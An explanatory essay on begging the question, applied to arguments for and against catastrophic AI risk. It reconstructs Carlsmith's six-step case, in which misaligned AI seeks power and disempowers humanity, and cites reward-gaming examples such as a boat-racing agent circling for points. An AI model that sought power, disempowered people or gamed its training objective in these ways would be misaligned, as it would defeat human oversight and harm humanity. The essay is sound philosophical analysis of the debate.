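# Question-Begging in Arguments For and Against Catastrophic AI Risk

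## The dispute over AI catastrophe and the charge of begging the question

An argument begs the question when one of its premises takes for granted the claim it is meant to establish. Texas State University's *Begging the Question* gives the example of arguing that celibacy is unhealthy because it is not healthy to exclude sexual activity from one's life. The reason restates the claim, so anyone who doubts the claim will doubt the reason just as much. (In everyday English, "that begs the question" often means only "that raises the question".) A single loaded word can also beg the question, though less visibly. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, someone argues that capital punishment is wrong because it requires an act of murder. Everybody agrees that murder is wrong, but they disagree about whether an execution is murder or justified killing, and the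 premise assumes that it is murder by using that word.

The charge of begging the question also recurs in the dispute over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on a global scale, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Reduced to one line, an argument for alarm might be that a superintelligence would defeat us because it is superintelligent, and an argument for calm might be that machines cannot think because they only compute.

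Hardly anyone argues so crudely in print, but critics find both patterns in serious work. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everybody. They define intelligence as predicting and steering the world. Neil Chilson, reviewing the book in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026), objects that it "assumes what it needs to prove" by including steering in the definition. He argues that any sufficiently intelligent system then counts as a world-shaping agent, so the danger follows from the definition.

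The accusation in the other direction is much older. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that a computer cannot understand anything merely by running a program, because a program only shuffles symbols according to their form. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, replied that Searle had assumed the disputed point. AI researchers of the time hypothesised that the right arrangement of symbol-shuffling would produce what minds produce, and Searle's key premise was that no such arrangement could. That premise, they wrote, was "carrying 90 percent of the weight" of an almost identical conclusion. The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the system he had imagined understands nothing, and they rated the prospects of that style of AI as poor. They objected to his argument because an argument can beg the question even when its conclusion is true.

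The charge of begging the question matters more here than in most disputes about technology, because the event at issue has not happened. Engineers can estimate the risk of a dam failure from dams that have failed. There is no such record of AI catastrophes, and one that ended in extinction would come too late to settle the argument. Other evidence exists, such as the behaviour of present systems, but getting from it to a forecast takes a chain of reasoning, and the two sides disagree about the steps. Because observation can correct so little of this reasoning, a reader who mistakes a restatement of the conclusion for a reason to believe it becomes more confident without learning anything. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the main arguments, Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) report little consensus. A vocal minority treats extinction as the default outcome, other theorists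 think catastrophe unlikely but worth preparing against, and some doubt that the risk deserves even that much attention. Jakub Kraus, writing in Lawfare in December 2025, judged that Yudkowsky and Soares had left their central thesis unproven and perhaps could not prove it.

### Validity, soundness and unstated premises

An argument, by one definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation*, is a structure in which some statements, the premises, offer support to another, the conclusion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, a deductive argument is valid when its form rules out true premises with a false conclusion, and sound when it is valid and all its premises are true. A valid argument can have only false premises, as in this example from the philosopher James Pryor's *Vocabulary Describing Arguments*: all cats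 are reptiles, Bugs Bunny is a cat, so Bugs Bunny is a reptile.

Real arguments seldom arrive complete. Logicians call an argument with a missing part an enthymeme, and Lander University's *Enthymemes* describes the missing statement as implied but not declared. "Machines cannot think, because they only compute" is an enthymeme. Written out, it has two premises:

1. Machines only compute.
2. Nothing that only computes can think. (Unstated.)
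3. So machines cannot think.

The argument is now valid, and it clearly depends on line 2. Someone who suspects that human thinking is a kind of computing will reject that line, and someone undecided about whether machines can think will be undecided about it too, for much the same reasons. This was hard to see in the short version because its one stated premise sounds like a plain fact about computers.

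Pryor notes that writers leave out premises that are too obvious to state, and sometimes leave out contentious ones as well. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the reasoning of Marc Andreessen, a technology investor who dismisses the idea of AI destroying humanity as unfounded speculation. Andreessen states that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, but the reconstruction has to add the premise that claims of AI catastrophe are extraordinary. He neither states nor defends that premise. There may be good grounds for it, but a reader who is undecided about the danger may well be undecided about the premise too.

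Unclear words can also cause equivocation, in which a word changes sense between premises so that they no longer connect. The textbook example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, is that the end of life is death, happiness is the end of life, and so death is happiness. The word "superintelligent" can cause the same problem. If it means "able to beat humanity in any contest", a superintelligence would defeat us by definition, but it becomes hard to show that anyone could build one. If it means "much better than people at cognitive work", it is easier to believe that such a machine could be built, but someone still has to show that being much better is enough to defeat us. An argument equivocates if it uses the weaker sense to predict that the machine will exist and the stronger sense to predict that it will defeat us.

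Unlike equivocation, begging the question does not make an argument invalid. Every question-begging argument is valid, as Fallacy Files' *Begging the Question* points out, and is also sound if its premises are true. For example, "Machines cannot think, so machines cannot think" is valid because its conclusion repeats its premise.

Such an argument lacks independent support, meaning reasons for its premises that still carry weight with someone who doubts the conclusion. Suppose that premises A and B together entail a conclusion C. C is then true whenever A and B are both true, so P(A and B) ≤ P(C). A reader who gives C a 10% chance must, to be consistent, give A and B together at most a 10% chance. If A and B seem more likely than that, the reader can restore consistency by raising the probability of C or by lowering that of A and B, and the argument's validity is not a reason to prefer either.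 Independent support for A and B can give the reader a reason to raise the probability of C.

If a smoke alarm sounds only when there is smoke, and it is sounding, then there is smoke. Someone who doubted that there was smoke could still hear the alarm and look up how reliable it is, without first accepting the conclusion. The useful test case is therefore a neutral reader, someone undecided about the conclusion who accepts ordinary evidence and reasoning. Philosophers disagree about exactly what begging the question is, but an argument that leaves a neutral reader's view unchanged has not done what people usually want arguments to do.

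### The terms of the AI debate

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. The term has never had a settled definition, and some people use it to mean little more than "real AI". A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave that term its standard definition in 2014.

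An AI system is misaligned when it has goals or behaviour that its designers did not intend. This definition covers any departure from what they intended, from the harmless to the catastrophic. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. It is misaligned, but it is no cause for concern. A system that would accept the permanent subjection of humanity in order to reach its goal is also misaligned. Evidence that developers often produce the first kind of misalignment is not yet evidence that they will produce the second, and an argument that treats it as such equivocates on the word "misaligned".

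The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant system might have a pointless or horrible one. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI whose only goal is to prove theorems, which could still use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers.

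### Carlsmith's six steps

Many versions of the case for catastrophe are in circulation. The most useful for testing comes from Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, because it breaks the case into separate claims about what will happen by 2070. With the short labels that Thorstad has given them, they are:

1. Possibility. People will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power (science, strategy and persuasion, for instance), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would do for those plans.
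2. Incentives. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Alignment difficulty. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would sometimes do so but still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Power-seeking. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and with large effects; Carlsmith suggests more than a trillion dollars of damage in total as a yardstick.
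5. Disempowerment. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith uses "misaligned" for failures that come from a system's objectives rather than its competence. A trading program that tries to make money but misjudges a stock has failed without being misaligned. He compares this distinction to the difference between an employee who gives a bad presentation and one who steals from the company.

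Each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps holding, so multiplying all six gives the probability of the whole chain. Six steps at 90% each yield only about 53%. Carlsmith put step 1 at around 65% and the whole chain at around 5%, which implies a probability of about 8% for steps 2 to 6 together, given step 1. In 2022 he raised the overall figure to above 10%. He called the original estimate "highly-unstable" and cautioned about attaching numbers to imprecise claims in a long argument.

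This argument is valid because its six steps together describe the catastrophe, so anyone who grants them all has granted the conclusion. That does not make it question-begging, because Carlsmith spends most of the report giving reasons for the individual steps, and a neutral reader can weigh those reasons one step at a time. Any persuasive force the argument has comes from those reasons, not from the numbered list itself.

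### Where the arguments and rebuttals attach

| Step | Usual support | Usual rebuttals |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Advantages of computers over brains; forecasts | Learning cannot produce AGI; machines only compute |
| Incentives | Planning systems are useful, and may emerge unplanned | Specialised tools without goals can do the work |
| Alignment difficulty | Orthogonality; instrumental convergence; training that instils the wrong goal | Intelligence brings better goals; present models behave well; developers control what they build |
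| Power-seeking | Instrumental convergence | Finding power useful is not the same as seeking it at any cost |
| Disempowerment | A superintelligence would outmatch us; AI systems could be very numerous; people may hand over control | Complex societies resist steering; people can intervene along the way |
| Catastrophe | Humanity would lose its long-term potential | A future without human control, or without humans, need not be bad |

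Carlsmith first supports step 1 by comparing brains with computer hardware. Neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, and signals travel roughly a million times faster in optical cable than in nerves. People who doubt the catastrophe have no special reason to doubt these figures, though the figures don't show that anyone will write the right software by 2070. In 2021, Carlsmith thought that AI systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. Companies now build language models into agents, as even Chilson, a hostile reviewer, grants.

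The objection that machines only compute may not rebut step 1, which concerns what AI systems can do. In Searle's thought experiment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out in full, a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules so well that his answers pass for a Chinese speaker's. Searle accepts that the man can do this but denies that he understands Chinese. Bales and colleagues stress that the case for catastrophe requires AI systems only to be very good at tasks that bring power, not to be conscious or have humanlike beliefs. To use Searle's conclusion against step 1, a critic needs the further premise that a system without real understanding could not outperform people at strategy or science, which Searle's argument does not establish.

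A recent variant replaces "computing" with "predicting the next word", which is what developers first train language models to do. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) connects this description to catastrophe, arguing that if these systems only predict the next word, it is hard to see why anyone should think them an existential threat. The paper then rejects the claim that this is all they do. Millière and Buckner, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), call the underlying mistake the Redescription Fallacy, in which a critic describes a system's operations in low-level terms and infers that it must lack some higher-level ability. They argue that the critic should instead ask whether those operations, suitably organised, carry out the same processes as a mind does, and that answering this requires experiments on trained models.

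The disagreement at step 2 is about what sort of AI people will want. Carlsmith thinks the strongest reason to expect planning systems is that so many valuable tasks call for planning. The engineer Eric Drexler holds that developers can and should build advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously and says it would comfort him considerably if planning systems turned out not to be uniquely useful. But he also describes a company that automates its chief executive's job with several modest programs, one to propose plans, another to predict their profits, and a third to check their legality. Together the programs pursue profit, though none does so alone.

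The orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and bad goals can go together, enters at step 3, mainly to answer an objection. The objection is that an AI as capable as a person would come to want roughly what people want, so building a safe one would be easy. The thesis blocks that inference but does not show that capable AIs will have bad goals. To show that, defenders of step 3 turn to how training goes wrong, and Bales and colleagues describe two cases. In one, developers rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it steered in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. In the other, a system that had to gather virtual apples while monsters attacked it learned to pick up shields and kept doing so in places with no monsters. These cases give a neutral reader evidence to examine, but they support misalignment only in a mild sense, and step 4 needs further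 argument.

Instrumental convergence is the main support for step 4, since an agent that finds power useful may well seek it. According to Thorstad, leading arguments for step 3 also rely on it, on the ground that it is hard to find useful goals that power would not help achieve. Undermining the thesis would therefore weaken both steps, which is why Thorstad targets it. He thinks its defenders have not established it in a strong enough form. Other critics attack the first or last step. Some doubt that systems powerful enough to disempower humanity are feasible by 2070. Some deny step 6, a claim about value that no finding about AI would settle. They hold, for example, that failing to bring future people into existence harms nobody, or that whatever replaced us might be wiser than we are.

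The claim that "a superintelligence would defeat us" belongs to step 5. Besides complaining about definitions, Chilson replies that markets, ecosystems and societies are too complex for any intelligence to predict and steer reliably. Bales and colleagues mention routes to power that do not need a superintelligence. Software is easy to copy, so many copies could cooperate, and people may hand control to systems that do useful work. A rebuttal aimed only at superintelligence does not address those routes. Two of Kraus's three open questions about Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis match steps in the argument, namely how hard alignment is (step 3) and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity (step 5). The third is what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system, which could change the odds at almost any step.

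*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs three rebuttals that circulate in the press, and not all of them are objections to a step in Carlsmith's argument. The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, that people will have chances to step in before things get out of hand, is an objection to step 5. But the Distraction Argument, made by Timnit Gebru, Melanie Mitchell and Nick Clegg among others, is that talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harms AI is doing now. That is a claim about what people should spend their time on, and someone could accept it while thinking all six of Carlsmith's steps probable.

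## How to tell whether an argument begs the question

A question-begging argument assumes its conclusion, but "assumes" is hard to define. If it means stating the conclusion outright, a writer can escape the charge by rewording the premise. If it means using premises that cannot all be true unless the conclusion is true, then every valid argument begs the question. Danilo Šuster (2020), in *Begging the Question – Proper Justification or Proper Conversation?*, illustrates the problem with an argument that firefighters must be strong men willing to face danger every day, so no woman can be a firefighter. The argument is valid and its conclusion does not appear among the premises, but something is plainly wrong with it.

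Walton (2006), in *Epistemic and Dialectical Models of Begging the Question*, distinguishes two kinds of circular argument. In an equivalence circle, the premise restates the conclusion in other words. The standard example, from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, argues that unbounded freedom of speech benefits the State because it serves the community that everyone should enjoy perfect liberty to express their sentiments. In a dependency circle, the premise makes a different claim, but its support depends on the conclusion. For example, Helen argues that tipping is a bad practice because people who receive tips feel undignified. When Bob asks why they feel undignified, she answers that tipping is a bad practice. Careful writers rarely publish equivalence circles, so readers of the dispute over AI should look for dependency circles. Philosophers disagree about what kind of dependence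 makes an argument defective.

### Begging as a breach of the rules of debate

The term "begging the question" goes back to Greek debating contests, in which one party had to establish a thesis by getting the other to concede premises. Aristotle described begging the question as asking the opponent to concede the thesis itself. He also described it as a failure of proof. He thought a demonstration should move from what we know better to what we know less well, and using a claim to prove itself does not do that. Modern theories derive from one or the other of these descriptions.

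Walton's account is dialectical, meaning it judges an argument as a move in a dialogue. Someone trying to prove a disputed conclusion must use premises that the listener accepts, or can come to accept, independently of that conclusion. The account suits a textbook case in which a bank manager asks Smith for a credit reference. Smith says his friend Jones will vouch for him. The manager asks how he knows Jones can be trusted, and Smith replies, "Oh, I assure you he can." The reply helps only if the manager already trusts Smith, but he asked for a reference to find out whether he should.

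Logicians have tried to turn this idea into formal rules. Under one rule, an answer to "Why A?" may use only premises that the questioner has accepted. Under another, nobody may ask "Why A?" while accepting A. Together these rules block simple circles, but Walton shows that they still allow a circular argument if people may change their minds. Suppose a questioner asks "Why A?", the other person answers "B", and she accepts A. She then stops accepting B and asks "Why B?", and he answers "A". Neither has broken a rule, and Walton concludes that some circular arguments are innocent. Yet if she accepted A only because of B, she lost her reason for A when she gave up B, so he is now relying on a premise she no longer has a reason to accept. The rules miss this because they don't take into account why she accepted A.

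A more important limitation for published arguments is that a dialectical account does not directly apply to a monologue. The philosopher David Lewis noted this in a letter that Šuster quotes, though he thought such an account the most promising kind. Someone writing a book about AI catastrophe cannot hear which premises a reader challenges.

Hazlett (2006), in *Epistemic Conceptions of Begging the Question*, takes the conversational idea further and defines the fault purely pragmatically, without mentioning knowledge or justification. Under his rule, speakers may use as premises only what they can reasonably expect the audience to accept, based on what the audience has said and anything else the speakers know about it. This explains how someone can reason well and still be unable to present the reasoning without begging the question. A woman who sees her own hands has good reason to believe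 that physical objects exist, but she would beg the question if she offered her hands as evidence to someone who doubts that anything physical exists.

Hazlett's rule gives a worse result when the listener is merely stubborn. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong gives this example: Mary lives in Ohio, and Ohio is the Buckeye State, so Mary lives in the Buckeye State. If a listener flatly denies that Ohio has that nickname, the speaker cannot expect him to accept the premise, so by Hazlett's rule the argument begs the question. But anyone can look up the nickname without knowing where Mary lives. *In Defense of the Objective Epistemic Approach to Argumentation* (Biro and Siegel, 2006) concludes that using the argument on such a listener is pointless but not question-begging. That seems right, because otherwise an opponent could make any argument question-begging just by refusing to grant a premise.

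### What anyone could know, and what the arguer believes

Aristotle's idea about the order of proof survives in epistemic accounts, which concern knowledge and reasonable belief. Biro and Siegel defend an objective version, which doesn't depend on who is arguing or what that person thinks. On their view, an argument begs the question if nobody in the situation could know or reasonably believe one of its premises without relying on the conclusion.

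In *Two Accounts of Begging the Question*, Ritola (2009) gives an example that fits the objective account well. Suppose we know that we live either in a world with a God, where our perceptions are reliable, or in a demon's world, where they are not. Someone argues, "I clearly and distinctly perceive that there is a God, so there is a God." Nobody could trust that perception without first establishing which world we live in, so the argument is useless to everyone.

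The account is less convincing about the argument that Jones is a man who has never married, so Jones is a bachelor. A clerk who has read the municipal registers can properly offer this as proof. But someone else might assume from a stereotype that Jones is a bachelor, infer that he has never married, and then forget where that belief came from. If this person offers the same argument, the reasoning is circular, even though anyone can check the registers. Biro and Siegel answer that in such cases the arguer begs the question but the argument does not.

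According to the subjective accounts that David Sanford and Sinnott-Armstrong developed, whether an argument begs the question depends on the arguer's actual beliefs. Sinnott-Armstrong's criterion is that an argument begs the question if the arguer's belief in a premise depends on their belief in the conclusion or on their reason for believing the conclusion. In Sanford's example, someone argues that all members of a club attended the University of Texas, that Twardowski is a member, and that Twardowski therefore attended the University of Texas. This begs the question if the arguer learned the first premise by asking every member, including Twardowski, but not if they learned it from a reliable informant.

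Looking at beliefs also exposes a habit of reasoning that Ritola describes. A man is convinced that his government follows a certain policy. When a report comes out that the government has broken the policy, he infers that the report must be false. He then counts the falsity of such reports as further evidence that the government follows the policy, which makes the next report easier to dismiss. People on either side of a long dispute can fall into this habit.

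Subjective accounts go wrong when nobody holds the belief in question. Ritola imagines two philosophers who do not yet believe in God and want independent support for trusting perception. They consider citing its past successes, but notice that they can trust their memories of those successes only if God exists. Neither has based any belief on the conclusion, yet the argument is still circular. Ritola adds that Sinnott-Armstrong's criterion needs a clearer statement of which kinds of dependence are illegitimate. If it counted too many, it would rule out even the inference from "all metal expands when heated" and "this is metal" to "this will expand when heated."

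Ritola keeps both accounts, which is sensible because they serve different purposes. To judge whether a person's belief is well founded, we need to know how that person came to hold it. To assess a published argument, a reader needs to know what evidence is available for its premises. An author may have begun to fear AI after watching a film, or to dismiss the fear out of loyalty to an employer, but the reader can still use any good evidence the author found later.

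### Evidence that a doubter can use

In 1984 the philosopher Frank Jackson approached question-begging by asking what arguments are for. Šuster, who builds on his answer, describes two uses. An argument can show a listener what follows from her existing beliefs, as when someone shows a friend that her own figures are inconsistent. It can also let the listener rely on the speaker's evidence. People who assert a premise imply that they have some evidence for it, so a listener who trusts them gains a reason to believe it too.

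For Jackson, an argument begs the question when any sane person who doubted its conclusion would have background beliefs that deprived the evidence for its premises of any force. Suppose someone argues that Fred is wealthy because he is an expert tax lawyer and expert tax lawyers are wealthy. A listener doubts the conclusion because Fred lives modestly. If she accepts that expert tax lawyers are wealthy, then to be consistent she must also doubt that Fred is one. But the speaker may know Fred's professional record, which his modest life does not discredit. The listener has then learned something new that bears on her doubt, so the argument does not beg the question against her.

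That definition shows why validity is not a fault, and it applies to books as well as conversations. Its weak point is the word "sane". In Plato's *Timaeus*, a speaker says that we must believe what the men of old said about the gods, because they called themselves the gods' offspring and must have known their own ancestors. A listener who thinks divine parentage wildly improbable has no reason to accept this testimony. But people usually know who their parents are, so a listener more open to the existence of gods could sanely give it some weight. Whether the argument begs the question therefore depends on whose background beliefs we use to judge it.

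Šuster combines Jackson's account with the dialectical one. He argues that debaters have rules against certain premises because the evidence for those premises cannot persuade someone who doubts the conclusion, and without such rules the debate would repeat itself endlessly. Other philosophers are still looking for a formal definition. Elgin (2020), in *On Question-Begging and Analytic Content*, finds none of the existing analyses satisfactory and proposes that an argument begs the question if and only if its conclusion is part of the combined meaning of its premises. Ebert, in *Question-Begging Arguments as Ones That Do Not Extend Knowledge*, asks instead whether an argument could ever help an idealised, minimally competent knower to learn something.

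### Whether it is a fault at all

Richard Robinson denied in 1971 that begging the question is a fallacy, calling the ban on it "merely a rule of an old fashioned competitive game". He thought one could properly object to an argument only because its conclusion does not follow or because one does not accept its premises.

Roy Sorensen replied in 1996 with a deliberately outrageous argument. Its only premise is that begging the question is a fallacy, and its conclusion is that same claim. Robinson cannot object that this begs the question without admitting that there is such a fault. But, as Caravello, in *Breaking out of the Circle*, points out, Robinson can simply reject the premise, since his own view implies that it is false. Caravello offers him a harder case:

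1. One can properly condemn a deduction just in case it is invalid or unsound.
2. One can properly condemn this deduction.
3. So this deduction is invalid or unsound.

Line 1 is Robinson's own position, and the reasoning is valid. If line 2 is true, the deduction has true premises and is sound, which contradicts line 3. If line 2 is false, one cannot properly condemn the deduction, so by line 1 it must be sound, which requires line 2 to be true. Robinson can therefore neither accept the deduction nor reject it. However, the puzzle closely resembles the liar sentence, "this sentence is false", and a defender of Robinson could blame the contradiction on its self-reference.

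"I do not accept your premise" can describe two situations. The arguer may have left out evidence that would satisfy a doubter, or there may be no such evidence. More research can fix the first problem, but the second requires a different argument. Robinson is right that the charge of begging the question doesn't show whether the premise is true, but it does show what kind of repair the argument needs.

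### When evidence for a premise does not support the conclusion

Evidence for a premise normally supports whatever follows from the premise. In an example by the philosopher Crispin Wright, a man has eaten a large risotto of deadly toadstools. That is evidence that he has absorbed a lethal dose of toxin, and therefore that he will soon die. Philosophers say that the justification transmits from premise to conclusion.

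Wright also described cases in which the justification for a premise does not transmit to the conclusion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) reviews them. In one example, Jessica and Jocelyn are indistinguishable twins. You see a girl who looks just like Jessica, conclude that she is Jessica, and infer that she is not Jocelyn. The inference is valid, but the girl's looks support "she is Jessica" only if you already have some other reason to rule out Jocelyn. If you had seen a passport in Jessica's name, the same inference would be good, so whether justification transmits depends on the evidence as well as the argument.

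In another standard example, a visitor to a zoo sees a striped animal, concludes that it is a zebra, and infers that it is not a mule disguised as a zebra. Suppose that before looking she gives a zebra a probability of 0.60, a disguised mule 0.10, and some other animal 0.30. Zebras and disguised mules always look striped, and the other animals never do.

| Animal | Before looking | Chance of looking striped | Product | After looking |
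|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.857 |
| Disguised mule | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.143 |
| Another animal | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.70, and dividing each by 0.70 gives the last column. The stripes raise the probability of a zebra from 0.60 to 0.857. But "not a disguised mule" covers both the zebra and the other animals, so its probability falls from 0.90 (0.60 + 0.30) to 0.857. The evidence makes the premise more probable and the conclusion less probable, even though the premise entails the conclusion.

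The argument is still valid, and the animal is still no more likely to be a zebra than to be something other than a disguised mule, as validity requires. The stripes ruled out the other animals, whose probability had counted toward "not a disguised mule", but did not help her tell a zebra from a disguised mule. Stripes are equally probable on those two hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio (the probability of the evidence on one hypothesis divided by its probability on the other) is 1, and the odds of zebra to disguised mule remain six to one. Her confidence that no one has painted a mule must come from elsewhere, for instance from knowing that the disguise would be expensive, pointless and easy to detect.

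Suppose she also orders a genetic test that reports "zebra" for 99% of zebras and 1% of everything else. Starting from the original probabilities, a report of "zebra" would raise the probability of the premise from 0.60 to 0.993 and that of the conclusion from 0.90 to 0.998, so this evidence does support the conclusion. The distinction matters for AI because a system with dangerous goals might look just like a safe one, as the disguised mule looks just like a zebra.

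Wright's general test for spotting failures is whether the evidence supports the premise only given background information that includes the conclusion. This is a useful but fallible warning sign. Wright has described arguments that fit the pattern and still seem to strengthen their conclusions, as have Moretti and Piazza in *When warrant transmits and when it doesn’t*. Where one can assign even rough probabilities to the alternatives, it is safer to calculate whether the evidence strengthens the conclusion.

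The most famous disputed case is G. E. Moore's proof of an external world. Moore held up his hands, said that here was one hand and here was another, and concluded that there are things outside our minds. According to Wright, the experience of seeing a hand supports the premise only if one already has reason to believe in an external world, so the proof adds nothing. James Pryor disagrees, holding that seeing a hand can justify the belief that there is a hand without any prior justification for believing in an external world. McPherson's *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism* summarises Pryor's view as saying that Moore's argument can help to justify our belief but is ineffective against the sceptic.

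Pryor's position depends on distinguishing between justifying a conclusion and resolving doubt about it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission and Transmission Failure in Epistemology*, an argument resolves doubt when it can justify the conclusion even for someone who initially disbelieves it or withholds judgment. Most philosophers in this debate now agree that an argument can transmit justification without resolving doubt, as Moore's proof does on Pryor's account. An argument about AI needs to resolve doubt as well, because many of its readers are withholding judgment.

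The arithmetic also suggests that question-begging can be a matter of degree. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn, Mike Oaksford and Adam Corner have argued for this, using Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the zebra table, to measure how far a circular argument should shift a listener's belief. In the bank manager's case, suppose that 99% of honest applicants and 95% of dishonest ones would assure him that their friend is trustworthy. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.04, so a manager who thought Smith as likely to be honest as not should move from 50% to 51%. This shift is tiny, but larger than the one he should make on hearing "I am honest because I am honest". Many arguments that critics call circular contain a little evidence of this sort, so it is sensible to ask how much evidence they provide.

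### Faults that are easy to confuse with it

An argument can have an unsupported premise without begging the question. For example, someone might predict an AI catastrophe from the premise that computing power will double every year until 2040, but give no figures to support it. The premise may be false, but a reader can assess it by looking at chip production, without first deciding whether the catastrophe will happen.

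A valid argument can still beg the question, so invalidity is a separate flaw. Equivocation can involve either flaw, depending on how a critic reads the word that changes meaning. If the critic gives the word the meaning that makes the premises plausible, the argument usually becomes invalid, while the meaning that keeps the argument valid often makes one of the premises question-begging.

A claim is unfalsifiable if no possible observation would count against it, which means that every possible observation has a likelihood ratio of 1. Begging the question is a narrower problem because it concerns only the evidence someone has actually offered. "This girl is Jessica" is easy to test by asking for a passport, even though her looks do not help. Someone who explains away every contrary report, like the man who trusted his government, treats a testable claim as if it were unfalsifiable.

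In a harmless sense, every valid argument contains its conclusion. The rules of arithmetic already settle that 17 times 24 is 408, but most people have to work it out. The nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan complained of a fallacy opposite to begging the question, in which people call a premise question-begging as soon as they see that it would establish the conclusion. Šuster reports hearing an academic do this. In response to findings that drug prohibition had failed, the academic said that the opponent was usually biased in interpreting data, rejected the premise on that ground, and called it question-begging. A critic of AI risk commits the same fallacy by rejecting every premise that would imply that the risk is serious, as does a worried reader who rejects every premise that would imply that it is small.

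A description of a feedback loop can be mistaken for a circular argument. In Walton's example, an economist says that a state is in recession because people are leaving, that they are leaving because taxes are high, and that taxes are high because the recession has put people out of work. The economist may be correctly describing a feedback loop. Likewise, someone who says that better AI speeds up research and that faster research produces better AI is describing a loop that may or may not exist, and describing it is not in itself circular reasoning.

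Finally, a bad argument is not evidence that its conclusion is false. Sinnott-Armstrong imagines a lawyer who presents strong evidence that a client is innocent and then closes with "My client is innocent, because she is." The closing argument is worthless, but the evidence is as strong as before. The failure of a single argument removes only the support people had taken from it. If many able people had searched for a good argument for a claim and found none, that might lower one's confidence in the claim a little.

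### Whether a neutral reader exists

Jackson's "sane" doubter and the undecided reader raise the same difficulty, because everyone comes to an argument with background beliefs. People who are undecided about AI catastrophe hold different ones. One may think engineers usually fix dangerous faults in time, and another that companies usually cut corners. Both might put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still react very differently to news that a laboratory has found a fault in its system.

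Work on disagreement helps here. The philosopher David Christensen defends a conciliatory view, on which learning that a well-informed person disagrees with you is often a reason to become less confident. In his well-known example, two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. The first would beg the question if she reasoned that the answer is $43, so her friend must have made a mistake. She has to judge how reliable they both are without using the calculation in dispute. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging, and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen argues that this demand for independence, properly understood, does not have the bad consequences some philosophers feared, and that less conciliatory views face some of the same difficulties.

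Independence might require people to set aside so much that they have nothing left to judge with. Two friends who disagree about a bill can still rely on their records at mental arithmetic, but two experts who disagree about AI may also disagree about which past technologies are relevant, what counts as expertise, and how far to trust long chains of reasoning.

The neutral reader is therefore best understood as a role that a real person can play, with effort and never perfectly. Someone playing it sets aside their own conclusion about catastrophic risk and the reasoning behind it, but keeps the kinds of evidence that both sides rely on when discussing other subjects. Two people can sometimes do this conscientiously and still disagree, because a premise depends on a background belief that neither can settle. There is then no single neutral answer, and an honest critic will name the belief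 and explain how the answer changes with it.

### A test in six steps

The main idea of the following test, checking whether the evidence would persuade a doubter, comes from Jackson. Like the objective account, the test relies on the available evidence rather than the arguer's biography. It applies in the same way to arguments for alarm and arguments for calm.

1. State the conclusion at full strength. "AI could cause harm" and "AI will kill everyone" need very different support, and an argument for the former can easily pass for an argument for the latter.
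2. Add the unstated premises. McKeon (2015), in *Inference, Circularity, and Begging the Question*, recommends including whatever the listener would have to accept in support of the stated premises in order to accept the conclusion. If the conclusion turns up in that collection, the argument is circular.
3. Ask what an undecided person could cite for each premise, such as a measurement, an experiment, a historical record or a piece of reasoning. If there is nothing to cite on either side, the outcome will depend on who has the burden of proof, the duty to give reasons.
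4. Ask whether that evidence keeps its force for someone who doubts the conclusion. The zebra case shows what to look for, which is a rival hypothesis that would produce exactly the same evidence.
5. Check that each important word keeps one meaning throughout.
6. Give one of three verdicts. The argument gives a neutral reader reason to believe its conclusion, or it gives reason to believe only a weaker conclusion, or it moves only those who already agree.

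An argument can give readers a reason to believe its conclusion without proving it. It can receive the most favourable verdict by making the conclusion noticeably more probable, even if a careful reader still thinks the conclusion is unlikely.

The argument about firefighters shows how the steps work together. It concludes that no woman can be a firefighter, and its unstated premise, that no woman is a man, is true by definition. An undecided person could cite fitness standards to show that firefighters must be strong and accident records to show that they face danger, but she could cite nothing to show that they must be male unless she already thought that women cannot do the job. If the writer replies that "men" meant "people", the premise that firefighters must be men becomes easy to defend, but the conclusion no longer follows. The fitness standards, together with evidence that some women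 do not meet them, show that some women cannot be firefighters, and the same reasoning applies to some men. So the argument gives a neutral reader reason to believe only this weaker conclusion, which few people would have disputed.

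## Who has to prove what

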